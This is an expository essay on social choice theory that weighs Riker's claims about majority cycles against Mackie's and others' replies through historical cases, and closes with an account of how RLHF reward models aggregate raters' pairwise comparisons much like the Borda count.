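Riker's evidence came mainly from history. Kurrild-Klitgaard credits him with the first two real-world examples of majority cycles, in papers from 1958 and 1965. *Liberalism Against Populism* examined several episodes from American politics.

Such cases are difficult to prove because of how legislatures vote. Members usually choose first between an amendment and the original bill, then between the winner and no bill. If the amendment passes, they never vote on the original bill against no bill. A historian who claims that the three options formed a cycle must infer how the majority would have voted on that pair, and must also assume that members voted sincerely on the other two. Mackie, in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, similarly argues that a group can easily overlook a cycle because it seldom votes on every pair.

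### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to pay for school construction. Members adopted the Powell amendment, named after Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, which denied the money to areas with segregated schools. The amended bill failed. According to Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, Riker first suggested that either the House had a natural cycle or opponents of school aid voted strategically to defeat a majority that wanted it.

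A killer amendment can work in either of these two ways, depending on whether the opponents of aid really preferred the amended bill to the original. In both cases the opponents vote for the amendment and then against the bill, so the House votes are identical. It may also be that the original bill never had a majority, in which case the amendment did not change the outcome.

Riker later dropped the claim of a natural cycle and revised his estimates of members' preferences. He then had to explain why the members who wanted both aid and desegregation didn't vote against the amendment, which could have saved the bill. He argued that their constituents would not have accepted that vote. On his account the constituents' preferences were irrational, since they would punish the one vote that could have given them school aid.

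Mackie objects that the same issues came up again in 1957, and that members who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did vote strategically that time. He thinks this refutes Riker's second account, because constituents who could prevent a member from voting strategically in one year should have been able to do so in the next.

The 1957 votes are good evidence that voters at home did not make strategic voting impossible, but they are weaker evidence about 1956. After one bill had died, a member could more easily explain a vote against the amendment by pointing to that defeat. Members may also have learned from it. Still, if opponents of a bill can use a manoeuvre only until the other side has seen it once, it is less of a threat than Riker supposed.

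There is some evidence that killer amendments have succeeded more than once. In theory they should always fail, because a bill's supporters can anticipate them and vote against them. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) examines why some succeed anyway and how practical politics limits members' ability to vote strategically. Its two new cases come from the Reconstruction era after the American Civil War. The paper supports Riker's general idea that constituents can constrain legislators, even if he was wrong to apply it to the school bill.

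### The Wilmot Proviso

In 1846 President James Polk asked Congress for emergency money, in effect to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico. Northern Democrats in the House moved an amendment, known as the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in any land acquired. The proviso is central to Riker's account of how slavery broke up an existing majority.

According to Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Riker made two claims about it. The first is that the House initially got the outcome its members liked least, neither the money nor the ban. The second is that members' preferences cycled among three options: the money alone, the money with the ban, and neither.

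Mackie replies that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record, and that there is no cycle once the vote is read correctly. He accepts that the appropriation failed at first but blames mischief and blunders rather than deep instability in what members wanted. He bases his own account of how Congress defeated the Proviso on an analysis of members' recorded votes.

Anyone can check the record to see whether Riker misread the vote. It is harder to tell whether a bill failed through blunders or because the majority was unstable, since an unstable majority also gives people opportunities for mischief. But if Mackie is right about the vote, Riker has no positive evidence for a cycle, and blunders are the simpler explanation.

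### The election of 1860

The 1860 presidential election is an example of voting rules disagreeing more than of a cycle. Abraham Lincoln won about 40 per cent of the popular vote and a majority in the electoral college. Stephen Douglas, the northern Democrat, came second in the popular vote but last in the electoral college, behind John Breckinridge, a southern Democrat, and John Bell. In Riker's view, a result like this depends as much on the voting rule as on the voters.

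Each voter named only one candidate, so the rest of the rankings have to come from historical judgment. Tabarrok and Spector (1999) reconstructed them in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, and Ratliff (2016) reprints the result in *1860 Presidential Election* as percentages of the electorate. These percentages give the following head-to-head results.

| Contest | Winner | Result |
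|---|---|---|
| Douglas against Lincoln | Douglas | 58–42 |
| Douglas against Bell | Douglas | 58–42 |
| Douglas against Breckinridge | Douglas | 79–21 |
| Bell against Lincoln | Bell | 52–48 |
| Bell against Breckinridge | Bell | 77–23 |
| Lincoln against Breckinridge | Lincoln | 63–37 |

Douglas is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. He would also win a runoff against Lincoln and the Borda count.

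Mackie (2009), in *Antebellum politics concluded*, likewise finds that Douglas wins under five rules, including head-to-head comparison, the Borda count and a runoff. But Mackie puts Lincoln second and Bell third, while Tabarrok and Spector's reconstruction puts Bell ahead of Lincoln. Fewer than 2 per cent of voters would need to rank Lincoln and Bell the other way round for their order to change.

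The finding that Douglas would have beaten Lincoln is much more secure. To beat Douglas, Lincoln would have needed about a third of those who voted for Bell or Breckinridge. In the reconstruction he has 6 per cent of them, and it is hard to imagine Breckinridge's southern supporters preferring the leader of an antislavery party to Douglas.

Douglas's lead over Bell is less certain, because it depends on the second choices of Lincoln's voters. In the reconstruction, 47 per cent of them prefer Bell to Douglas. If about two thirds did, Bell would beat Douglas. If Mackie were also right that Lincoln beat Bell, there would be a cycle, with Douglas beating Lincoln, Lincoln beating Bell and Bell beating Douglas. A cycle in 1860 therefore requires two changes to the reconstruction, one of them large. That makes it unlikely, but the ballots cannot rule it out.

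Mackie attributes Lincoln's victory to the voting rules. With four candidates, plurality voting did not register many voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln, and the electoral college magnified the effect. He argues that defenders of democracy need not defend this system, which he considers clumsy and deliberately antimajoritarian. He also thinks the South might have seceded even if Douglas had won.

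This is a reasonable defence of majority rule, but it concedes part of Riker's case, because the rule in use elected Lincoln, who would probably have lost to Douglas head-to-head. Mackie can say that a better rule would have avoided this, but Riker would ask who decides which rule is better. Five rules agree on Douglas, which is a stronger reply to Riker than the absence of a cycle, since rules that work so differently rarely share a bias.

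### Other alleged cycles, and the replies to Mackie

Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, set out to examine every serious empirical claim of a cycle, and the mistakes he reports tend to occur when scholars infer preferences from voting records. Riker saw a cycle at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 among three ways of choosing the president: a joint ballot of both chambers of the legislature, separate ballots in each chamber, and electors in the states. Mackie (2003), in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, argues that Riker treated similar proposals as the same one. If a convention rejects one plan and later accepts a slightly different one, a historian who treats the two as the same plan will think the majority reversed itself. On Mackie's reading, the cycle disappears when the proposals are treated separately.

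Other scholars' cases had similar problems. John Blydenburgh claimed to have found a cycle among a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax in the House debates over the Revenue Act of 1932. Mackie (2009) replies in *Other cycles debunked* that Blydenburgh needed two assumptions to fill in members' rankings, and that the cycle disappears if one is dropped or the other is applied consistently. Bjurulf and Niemi reported three cycles in Scandinavian parliaments, but they also had to rely on more than the recorded votes in at least one case, about building a hospital.

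Hinich (2005), reviewing Mackie's *Democracy Defended* under the same title, calls his interpretation of the social choice literature excessively argumentative. Dowding criticizes Mackie's theory but considers the historical chapters the best part of the book. He notes that critics faulted Riker's school for surveying nearly 3,000 years of politics and finding only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. Mackie has an answer to each example, and Dowding thinks his strongest argument is the modest one that agenda manipulation sometimes happens but is not everywhere.

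Dowding adds that strategic voting may still be common. He guesses that at most 5 to 10 per cent of voters in elections vote tactically in the usual sense. But he thinks that settling for one of the names on the ballot is also tactical, and searching roll-call votes could not show that strategic voting in this broader sense is rare.

Levmore objects to where Riker and Mackie looked for cycles. He assumes for the sake of argument that Mackie is right about every case, but argues that disproving a theorist's examples does not disprove the theory. If some of the patients a doctor cites as evidence that obesity causes heart attacks never had one, obesity may still cause heart attacks. Levmore admits that a large sample showing no effect would be different. But he thinks Congress is the wrong place for such a test, because its rules and party discipline limit the options members can consider together.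 He expects cycles to be more common in informal groups, followed by primaries with many candidates.

The 253 elections partly provide the large sample that Levmore wanted, since many of them had several parties and none of Congress's procedural limits. They do not include primaries or votes in small groups, for which his evidence is mostly everyday experience, such as a class voting on the date of an extra lecture.

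Levmore also argues that opponents of a majority can often create a cycle if they are allowed to keep adding options. Suppose most members of a legislature want to give Egypt $1 billion in aid. An opponent can propose requiring Egypt to spend the money in the United States, or raising the sum to $1.2 billion, and keep going until some proposal splits the majority. This suggests that how many cycles we observe depends partly on who may make proposals and when debate has to stop. Congress and many other legislatures stop debate by limiting the return of rejected motions. After rejecting two motions and passing a third, they normally need more than a simple majority to bring back the first, even if most members prefer it to the one they passed.

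## Whether cycles leave the popular will without meaning

Riker claims that majorities often cycle, that different voting rules often give different results, and that the people who control procedure exploit both. Survey evidence suggests that cycles among parties are rare, but it covers little else, and several of his critics answer him without relying on it. They grant that majorities cycle but deny that this makes the popular will meaningless.

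Ingham points out that "cycle" has two meanings. A group may change its decisions over time, replacing A with C, C with B and B with A. Or majorities may prefer C to A, B to C and A to B, whatever the group decides. Riker's argument about meaning needs only the circular preferences, since they ensure that a majority would have preferred something else to whatever the group chose. The stability of legislatures therefore does not rebut his argument. Ingham faults Mackie for treating the stable decisions of laboratory committees as evidence against the theorems about cycles, because the experimenters had deliberately given those committees preferences without a Condorcet winner to see how they would behave.

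### Three options in a cycle and one outside it

Here is a new group of nine voters with four options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, A, D |
| 1 | C, A, B, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 1 | D, B, C, A |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by six votes to three. All three beat D by five to four. These voters have no single preferred option, but it doesn't follow that any option will do. Five of the nine voters rank D last, and no order of pairwise votes can elect it, because it loses to every other option. The Borda count also ranks D last, with 12 points against 14 for each of the others.

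Riker could reply that plurality rule elects D, because D has four first places, more than any other option. It does, but that is an objection to plurality rule. A majority rejects D in the rankings, whether or not the voting rule reflects this.

A better reply in Riker's defence is that a cycle may include nearly every option. In McKelvey's theorem about policies in a space, it takes in virtually everything, so there is almost nothing left for majority voting to exclude. Critics then need a stricter test, such as membership of the uncovered set. Mackie reports that William Bianco and colleagues reanalysed a range of earlier committee experiments and found that this set predicted 93 per cent of the outcomes. When opinion clusters around the centre, the set shrinks as voters are added, and with 435 voters it is practically a point. But when the question is purely how to divide a sum of money,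 the set is about as large as the whole range of divisions. The critics' case against Riker is therefore strong where people broadly agree on what a reasonable policy looks like, but weak where they are fighting over shares.

Options in a cycle can also differ greatly in how much support they have. In an example of Mackie's, one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z; 49 rank them Z, X, Y; and 49 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y by 50 to 49, Y beats Z by 50 to 49, and Z beats X by 98 to 1. If a chair puts Y against Z and then the winner against X, sincere voters elect X, although all but one of them prefer Z to X.

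It would be odd to call these three options tied. If one voter changed their mind about X and Y, Y could become the Condorcet winner. If one voter instead changed their mind about Y and Z, Z could. X would need 49 voters to change their minds about X and Z. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51. Riker would question the use of the Borda count, and he would have a point if the choice were between Y and Z, but we can see that X is the worst of the three without relying on a contested theory of voting.

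### Whether Riker's liberalism survives his own argument

Riker thought his premises refuted populism but not liberalism, which requires only that voters can remove officials. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn in 1986, and Mackie later, replied that voters remove officials by voting, so if votes mean nothing, removal means nothing either. Dowding answered that removal still deters if bad officials are removed more often than good ones.

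Ingham goes further and argues that Riker has the implications backwards. Under one hypothetical rule, voters name a candidate, someone rolls a hundred dice, and the incumbent loses only if a challenger has a majority and every die shows a six. Voters can remove the incumbent under this rule, so it meets Riker's condition, but no official would worry about being removed. Dowding asks only for "some correlation" between conduct and removal, but he could exclude this case by requiring an appreciable one.

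Ingham's other case is harder to deal with. In a regime he calls "class rule", anyone may stand for office, but only members of a privileged class do. They share a view of good policy that nobody outside the class accepts, and they care more about enacting it than about keeping their seats. Any majority can always remove an incumbent, but the successor will hold the same view. On Riker's account, this regime is not undemocratic, however unpopular its policies. To explain what is missing, one has to say that officials ignore what citizens want, but Riker held that phrases like "what citizens want" are meaningless.

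Riker has a partial defence, because he valued elections as protection against oppression and waste and never claimed that they gave citizens control over policy. Voters can judge officials by some standards that need no theory of the popular will. If an official steals from the treasury, practically everyone is worse off, and voters can punish the theft without agreeing on anything else. This defence doesn't extend far beyond such cases. It can't cover every policy that an overwhelming majority opposes, because when there are at least as many options as people, every policy can face that much opposition. If a hundred people share out $100 and each cares only about their own share, there is always someone whose share the other 99 would rather split among themselves.

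Ingham argues that direct democracy doesn't have this problem. In an assembly where laws need a majority, any majority can block any proposal, and we can tell that it has this power without knowing what it wants. Thomas Hobbes defined the will of the people roughly as whatever the popular assembly enacts. So if Riker's premises are right, they give more support to the assemblies and referendums he distrusted than to the elections he defended.

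But the power to block proposals doesn't help members much if they cannot use it well. The three voters who faced the adaptive agenda setter could have rejected any of her proposals by majority, yet they ended up with a policy that all of them liked less than the one they started with. Ingham accepts that cycles may make direct control less attractive, but he tentatively argues that people with inconsistent preferences still do better to keep control than to hand it to others whose interests conflict with theirs. That seems right if members can make proposals themselves, but if one person writes all the proposals, the members have already handed over much of their control.

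### Many majorities in control at once

Ingham leaves room for a defense of electoral democracy, but thinks its defenders need to explain how elections make officials respond to citizens. He compares citizens to a taxi passenger, who controls the destination without touching the wheel if the driver would take him wherever he wanted to go. Applying this to a country requires saying what it means for a government to do what citizens want when their majority preferences cycle.

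Any general rule for this has an awkward consequence. Ingham shows that if it covers profiles without a Condorcet winner, the government must sometimes do one of the following:

- treat citizens unequally,
- choose one policy when everybody prefers another,
- drop one policy for another after a change of opinion that made the first more popular than the second.

Ingham takes cycles as a reason to define responsiveness carefully rather than give up on it. His *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016) offers a formal theory in which majorities can have control even if every policy loses to some other. The model covers incumbents who only redistribute money, a setting where cycles are unavoidable. The central claim of his *Rule by Multiple Majorities* is that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

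Rival majorities can each have control, in the sense that each would get whatever its members agreed to demand, even when no single outcome is the one the people want. This sounds contradictory if one pictures "the majority" as a single body of people. According to *Complexities of Majority Voting*, that picture may fit majorities of religion, ethnicity or class, but majorities of opinion form and re-form with each question. Suppose an incumbent who wants to be re-elected has to divide $100 among three voters, and would meet any demand on which two of them agreed. If voters 1 and 2 both insisted on $50 each, they would get it, and the same is true of voters 2 and 3. Both statements can be true because they concern what would happen if a pair agreed. The two pairs can't make their demands at the same time, since voter 2 belongs to both, and any two majorities of the same group share at least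 one member.

A pair of voters may not be able to keep to its demand. If voters 1 and 2 hold out for $50 each, the incumbent can turn to voter 3, who would otherwise get nothing, and buy that vote for $10. Voters 1 and 2 then each have a reason to settle for less than $50 to avoid being left out. If the three keep undercutting each other, the incumbent can keep most of the money. The adaptive agenda setter exploited the same weakness, as her voters couldn't promise each other to reject a proposal. How much control majorities have therefore depends on parties, unions and other organisations that let people make joint demands and stick to them. Defending popular control in this way also means conceding something to Riker, because the defence doesn't claim that there is a single popular will behind that control.

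### Losers who can hope to win

Cycles may even be good for democracy. Pluralist political scientists hold that a democracy is more stable when its divisions cut across one another, so that people who disagree about religion may agree about wages. Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, noticed that these are essentially the same patterns of opinion that social choice theorists associate with cycles and judge unfavorably.

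In a town where 60 residents belong to one community and 40 to another, and everyone votes with their own community on every question, majorities never cycle and the 40 never win. If majorities cycle instead, today's losers can hope to win later on the same question, even if nobody changes their mind. Miller concluded that losers with this hope are more likely to accept the system. Grofman and Uhlaner, who distinguish six kinds of political stability, describe Miller's conclusion as a claim that the lack of one kind produces another, a general willingness to accept the basic rules.

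The example of three regions with local projects shows how a losing minority might recover part of its loss. North and East pass a joint bill that costs West 4. West can then join North to drop East's project, which reduces West's loss to 2. Nicholas Miller returned to the links between cyclical majorities, permanent winners and losers, and coalitions of minorities in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992).

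Mackie thinks Miller's defence of cycles is inconsistent. If cycles let any minority win, they also let extremists win with policies that most people oppose, which would anger more people than it reassured. Miller answers that voters who look ahead keep outcomes near the centre. But then, Mackie says, a minority far from the centre has hardly any more hope than it would without cycles. He adds that coalitions can change without a cycle. If five voters' positions are arranged like the five dots on a die, the voter in the middle can form six different three-person majorities with the other four, and all six would choose the same central policy.

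Mackie's dilemma is persuasive for questions on which opinion has a centre. It has less force for the division of money, where the stricter test excluded almost nothing and losers have a real chance of winning later. Being a permanent loser also hurts most there, so Miller's argument still holds for a smaller but important set of questions. But that argument depends on West being able to make a proposal. If North's representative alone decides what comes to a vote, the cycle helps North.

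None of this contradicts Riker's claim that outcomes do not express a popular will, but Miller replies that a democracy may be better off without one.

### Votes as evidence of something else

Riker assumed that populists think the people's will is whatever the right voting procedure produces. The philosopher Joshua Cohen replied in 1986 that he could think of no theorist who held this view. According to Mackie, Cohen and others treat the general will as a standard that exists apart from any vote, such as what would serve the common good. On this view, an election is like a criminal trial. A trial doesn't make the defendant guilty, but a well-designed one gives good evidence of guilt, though it sometimes reaches the wrong verdict.

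If the options have a correct ranking, at least one of the majorities in a cycle must be mistaken, and the sizes of the majorities help to show which. In Mackie's example with 99 voters, Z beats X by 98 to 1, which is strong evidence that Z is better. The other two majorities are 50 to 49, which is almost no evidence. The sensible conclusion is that one of these two narrow majorities is wrong, and X cannot be the best option whichever one it is.

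The quality of the evidence depends on the voters. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right about a pair of options, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each has a 45 per cent chance. When voters copy each other, Mackie notes, the group does no better than its average member. Work by Peyton Young, and by Christian List and Robert Goodin, suggests that the voting rule matters less than the voters. With competent and independent voters, the Borda count is very good at finding the right answer, and even plurality is fairly good.

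Mackie says he once thought this reply was enough to defeat Riker but later changed his mind. Someone who shares Riker's premises can accept that a correct answer exists and still deny that votes reveal it, because an agenda setter or strategic voters may have produced the result. In the 99-voter example, a chair can get X elected whether or not X is the correct answer.

Error is also an unlikely explanation for lopsided cycles in a large electorate. If a million people cycle by two to one on each pair of options, they probably want different things or understand the question differently, because independent mistakes about a shared question would hardly ever produce such majorities. Defenders of the epistemic view can accept that some decisions have no correct answer and that any agreed convention will then do. But Riker would still ask who chooses the convention, since that choice may decide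 the outcome.

### Talking before voting

Discussion might prevent the cycle from arising. The political theorist David Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make people's preferences single-peaked, and that a deliberating group can choose different voting rules for different kinds of question. Both would make the group less vulnerable to Riker's argument than one that simply adds up preferences. In List's version, people who talk need only agree on what the disagreement is about, not on the answer.

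The example of nine voters and four options shows how little agreement would be needed to remove the cycle. If A, B and C are placed on a line with B in the middle, six of the nine voters already fit that line, because they don't rank B last of the three. The others are the voter who ranks the options C, A, B, D and the two who rank them D, C, A, B. If discussion leads those two to rank B above A, B beats A by five to four, C by six to three and D by five to four. This removes the cycle even though one voter still doesn't fit the line.

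Deliberative polls can be used to test this. The organisers bring a sample of citizens together, give them information and time to discuss an issue, and ask their opinions before and after. In a 2013 paper, List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared rankings in such polls and found that discussion brought them closer to a single line. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found the same in an experiment within one deliberative poll. Ingham considers their result convincing as far as it goes, but compares the experiment to testing a remedy on people who don't have the disease, because the participants already had a Condorcet winner before they started talking. The experiment therefore couldn't show that discussion ends a cycle.

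Ingham also doubts the reasoning behind the hypothesis. Agreement about which dimensions matter prevents cycles only if people agree that there is just one. The three legislators who argued about schools and roads agreed that the question was how much to spend on each, yet any combination they chose could still lose to another. Ingham does not see why talking should persuade people to reduce two real dimensions to one, though he accepts that only evidence can settle whether it does. Mackie adds that discussion can drive people apart. Citizens who agree on ending a war may find each other's reasons repellent and cooperate less after hearing them.

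Even when deliberation succeeds, somebody still has influence over the result. B won in the example because the discussion put B in the middle. If the two voters who rank the options A, B, C, D had instead come to see C as the compromise and ranked it above B, C would have beaten A, B and D. In a group this evenly divided, whoever frames the discussion can decide which option wins. Riker would have recognised this as heresthetics, although it is more open than hiding an option from the voters because participants can dispute the framing.

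### Giving reasons for the choice

In the remaining reply, a group may have several defensible options, and the question is what makes it legitimate to choose one. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn start from the fact that governing involves conflicting goals, and they think Arrow's theorem describes that conflict correctly. They hold that a legitimate government has to explain how it traded the goals off. They argue that some choice can always be explained this way, but not every choice can. On their account, a choice can therefore be legitimate without being the only defensible one.

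A simple test illustrates how this could work, though it is much cruder than a full theory. Under this test, a choice is justified if, for every rejected option, it either beats that option or beats another option that does. With the nine voters, a committee can justify A. A beats B and D, and although it loses to C, it beats B, which beats C. The committee could justify B or C in the same way, but not D, which beats nothing.

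But X passes the same test in Mackie's 99-voter example. X beats Y, and Y beats Z, so the committee can explain rejecting Z, although 98 voters would find the explanation absurd. A useful theory of reasons has to specify which reasons are good enough and how much the size of a majority counts.

Mackie raises a similar objection to the legal scholar Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 1990 that the meaning of a collective decision lies in the reasons for it. They imagine a town that has to cut spending on schools, the fire service or the police. The schools have helped poor students get to college, arson is increasing, and councillors won office by promising better policing. Pildes and Anderson think there may be no common scale for comparing these reasons, and that the town can rationally choose any option that isn't clearly worse than the others. They add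 that if majorities cycle, institutions will settle on one option and citizens will get used to it. Mackie replies that the town might settle on an option like X, and that getting used to it wouldn't make it a good choice. He also thinks that councillors who say they can't compare jails with parks are letting the public down, because comparing them is their job.

Public reasons make agenda power easier to see. A chair who has to explain why the group voted on C first, or never voted on it, is in a weaker position than one who can just announce the result. But chairs can prepare good explanations, and the flying club's members might well have accepted the reasons for their agenda if anyone had asked for an explanation.

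### What remains of Riker's thesis

If all these replies succeed, Riker must give up the claim that voting outcomes are meaningless. We can learn from voting that the nine voters reject D and that almost nobody prefers X to Z. He must also give up the claim that his premises favour elections over other forms of democracy, because his liberalism cannot explain why class rule is bad without some account of what citizens want.

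He still holds that a result often doesn't show that the people wanted the winner more than any other option. This is true even without cycles. In the example of 21 voters, both B and C had a serious claim to win. Politicians who win such contests can fairly say that voters preferred them to some of the alternatives, but not that the people as a whole gave them a mandate for their programme.

Most of his claims about power also stand, because the replies still leave important decisions to somebody. The losers in Miller's reply need permission to make proposals, and a group that deliberates needs someone to frame the question. If the chair of the nine voters wants A, she can put it to the vote last, and sincere voters will elect it, although six of the nine prefer C to A. As long as all the options come to a vote, the voters' preferences limit her to A, B and C. To get D, she would have to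 keep the other three off the ballot, and she could do that just as easily if the majorities did not cycle.

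## How a reward model turns raters' comparisons into a ranking

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments fit one set of scores to all the comparisons at once, so they don't have to choose an order of votes as a committee chair does. The usual fitting method settles disagreements between raters in much the same way as the Borda count.

### The training procedure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from a base model, typically a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure, which has four steps:

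1. Developers choose a set of prompts and sample several responses to each from a language model.
2. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. If they rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking up into pairs.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these judgments. It can then score any response, including those that no rater has seen.
4. Developers train the base model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

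The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If response A's score exceeds B's by d, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score does not change these chances.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The best scores are those with the smallest total loss.

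In practice the reward model is a large neural network that reads the prompt and the response. Raters compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores have to carry over from rated responses to unrated ones, from the chosen prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to a wider population of users.

### One score for people who disagree

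Statisticians usually treat the Bradley–Terry fit as an estimate of each response's true quality. They assume that raters perceive this quality with some random error and that more data bring the scores closer to it.

Suppose, however, that 60 per cent of raters always prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one and the other 40 per cent always prefer the gentle one. The best fit scores the blunt answer 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of winning. The fit would be the same if every rater chose the blunt answer six times out of ten. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a divided population from an uncertain one, even with more comparisons of the same kind.

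With only two responses, this doesn't affect which one ranks higher, since any sensible rule would choose the one the 60 per cent prefer. With three or more, the fit has to weigh one group's preferences against another's across several pairs, and different methods can do this differently. The fit is therefore an aggregation rule, though its designers may not have thought of it as one. Halpern and colleagues complain that describing it as estimation hides the choice of rule.

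### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose that developers know what share of raters prefers each response in every pair, that the model can give each response to a prompt any score, and that developers draw both responses in each comparison from the same mix of candidates. The fitted scores then rank the responses by their Borda scores, the share of comparisons each would win against responses drawn from that mix.

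Raising one response's score slightly, while leaving the others alone, lowers the total loss if the response wins more comparisons than the scores predict and increases it if the response wins fewer. Neither can be true at the scores that minimize the loss, so every response's predicted share of wins must equal its actual share, which is its Borda score.

For any score t, the formula predicts the share of comparisons that a response with that score will win against the candidate mix. This share always increases with t. Each response's Borda score equals the predicted share at its fitted score, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

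The theorem assumes that the best scores are finite. If one response won every comparison, raising its score would always reduce the loss, and there would be no best fit.

The 21 voters from the first example of diverging rules can serve as raters here, with four responses that appear equally often.

| Response | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Place in the majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44 of 63 | 0.65 | 2nd |
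| C | 38 of 63 | 0.33 | 1st |
| A | 24 of 63 | −0.39 | 4th |
| D | 20 of 63 | −0.60 | 3rd |

C beats every other response head-to-head, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores give the wrong winner in two of the six pairs. They predict that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to C, although only 10 of the 21 do, and that 55 per cent prefer A to D, although only 8 do. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so a different set of scores could have matched all six.

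According to Halpern and colleagues, the result has a long and fragmented history. Ernst Zermelo already had the equation between predicted and actual wins, and Bradley and Terry were among those who rediscovered it. All of them assumed that preferences followed the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form, without that assumption, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for AI training in 2024.

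The theorem describes an ideal case. Real reward models are trained on limited data, with a network that cannot give every response its own score, so their rankings only approximate the Borda ranking. Some developers also replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority winner before fitting, which amounts to a different voting rule.

Where the approximation is good, the reward model favours compromise answers, as the Borda count does. Suppose five of nine raters rank a blunt answer first, a hedged one second and a rambling one third, while the other four rank them hedged, rambling, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others by five to four. But the hedged answer gets the higher score, because it wins 13 of its 18 comparisons and the blunt one wins only 10. Supporters of the Borda count would defend this result because nobody ranks the hedged answer last. Critics complain that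 the method favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Training against the score

In the last step, developers look for a model that maximises the average score of its responses minus a penalty. To calculate the penalty, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, which measures how far the two models' probabilities for the same responses differ, and divide it by a number β that they choose. A larger β means a smaller penalty.

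If training reaches the best possible solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). Suppose the base model gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time. With β at 1, the trained model gives B 42 per cent of the time and C 31 per cent. With β at 10, it gives B 96 per cent of the time, although 11 of the 21 raters prefer C to B. Training can therefore turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often users see each response.

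The penalty also preserves some of the base model's influence. Training makes B more frequent relative to C, but if the base model almost never gives B, the trained model may still mostly give C.

A light penalty can have odd results. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) used HelpSteer2, a data set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted a separate reward model to each attribute, counting simpler and shorter responses as better. They then used a standard method to train a small language model to score well on the average of the five, with the lightest of the three penalties they tried.

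The trained model collapsed into giving a generic apology for being unable to discuss politics. Judged by the reward models, its responses beat the base model's 89 per cent of the time on complexity and 85 per cent on verbosity, but only 32 per cent on helpfulness. Averaged over the five attributes, they still won 59 per cent of the time, so the collapsed model was an improvement by the preferences it was trained on.

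### Why no score can represent a cycle

A reward model cannot agree with every majority in a cycle, because its scores put the responses in a single order. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, some reward model agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Without cycles or ties, the majorities form a complete ranking, and the scores can follow it. Checking for cycles of three responses is enough, because three of the responses in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which makes A, B and C a cycle, or A beats C, which makes A, C and D a cycle.

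This result covers any way of fitting scores, not just Bradley–Terry. But it shows only that a suitable reward model exists when there is no cycle. The usual fit may not find that model, as the example with 21 raters shows.

When the majorities form a cycle, the fit has to contradict at least one of them. With the three-voter cycle and an equal mix, it gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, although raters divide two to one each time. With the 99 voters in Mackie's lopsided cycle, it ranks the options Z, Y, X. This ranking agrees with the 98 to 1 majority for Z over X but contradicts both of the 50 to 49 majorities, although another ranking would contradict only one.

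### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, assuming at least three raters who each independently draw a ranking of all n responses. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

We can make a rough version of the argument for three raters by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With 30 responses there are ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43 per cent. With 300 responses it is over 99 per cent. The true chances are higher, because this ignores cycles among responses from different groups.

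The result also holds when some responses tend to be better than others. In the Luce model, each response has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, each with a chance proportional to its weight. Cycles still become almost certain if the weights stay within fixed limits as responses are added.

The result about majority cycles requires the number of responses to grow, not the number of raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mistakenly describes it as a result about a growing pool of raters. In the Luce model, a rater prefers a response with weight 3 to one with weight 2 three times out of five. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights are unequal, a majority of a large enough panel will therefore almost certainly prefer the heavier response in every pair, so there will be no cycle.

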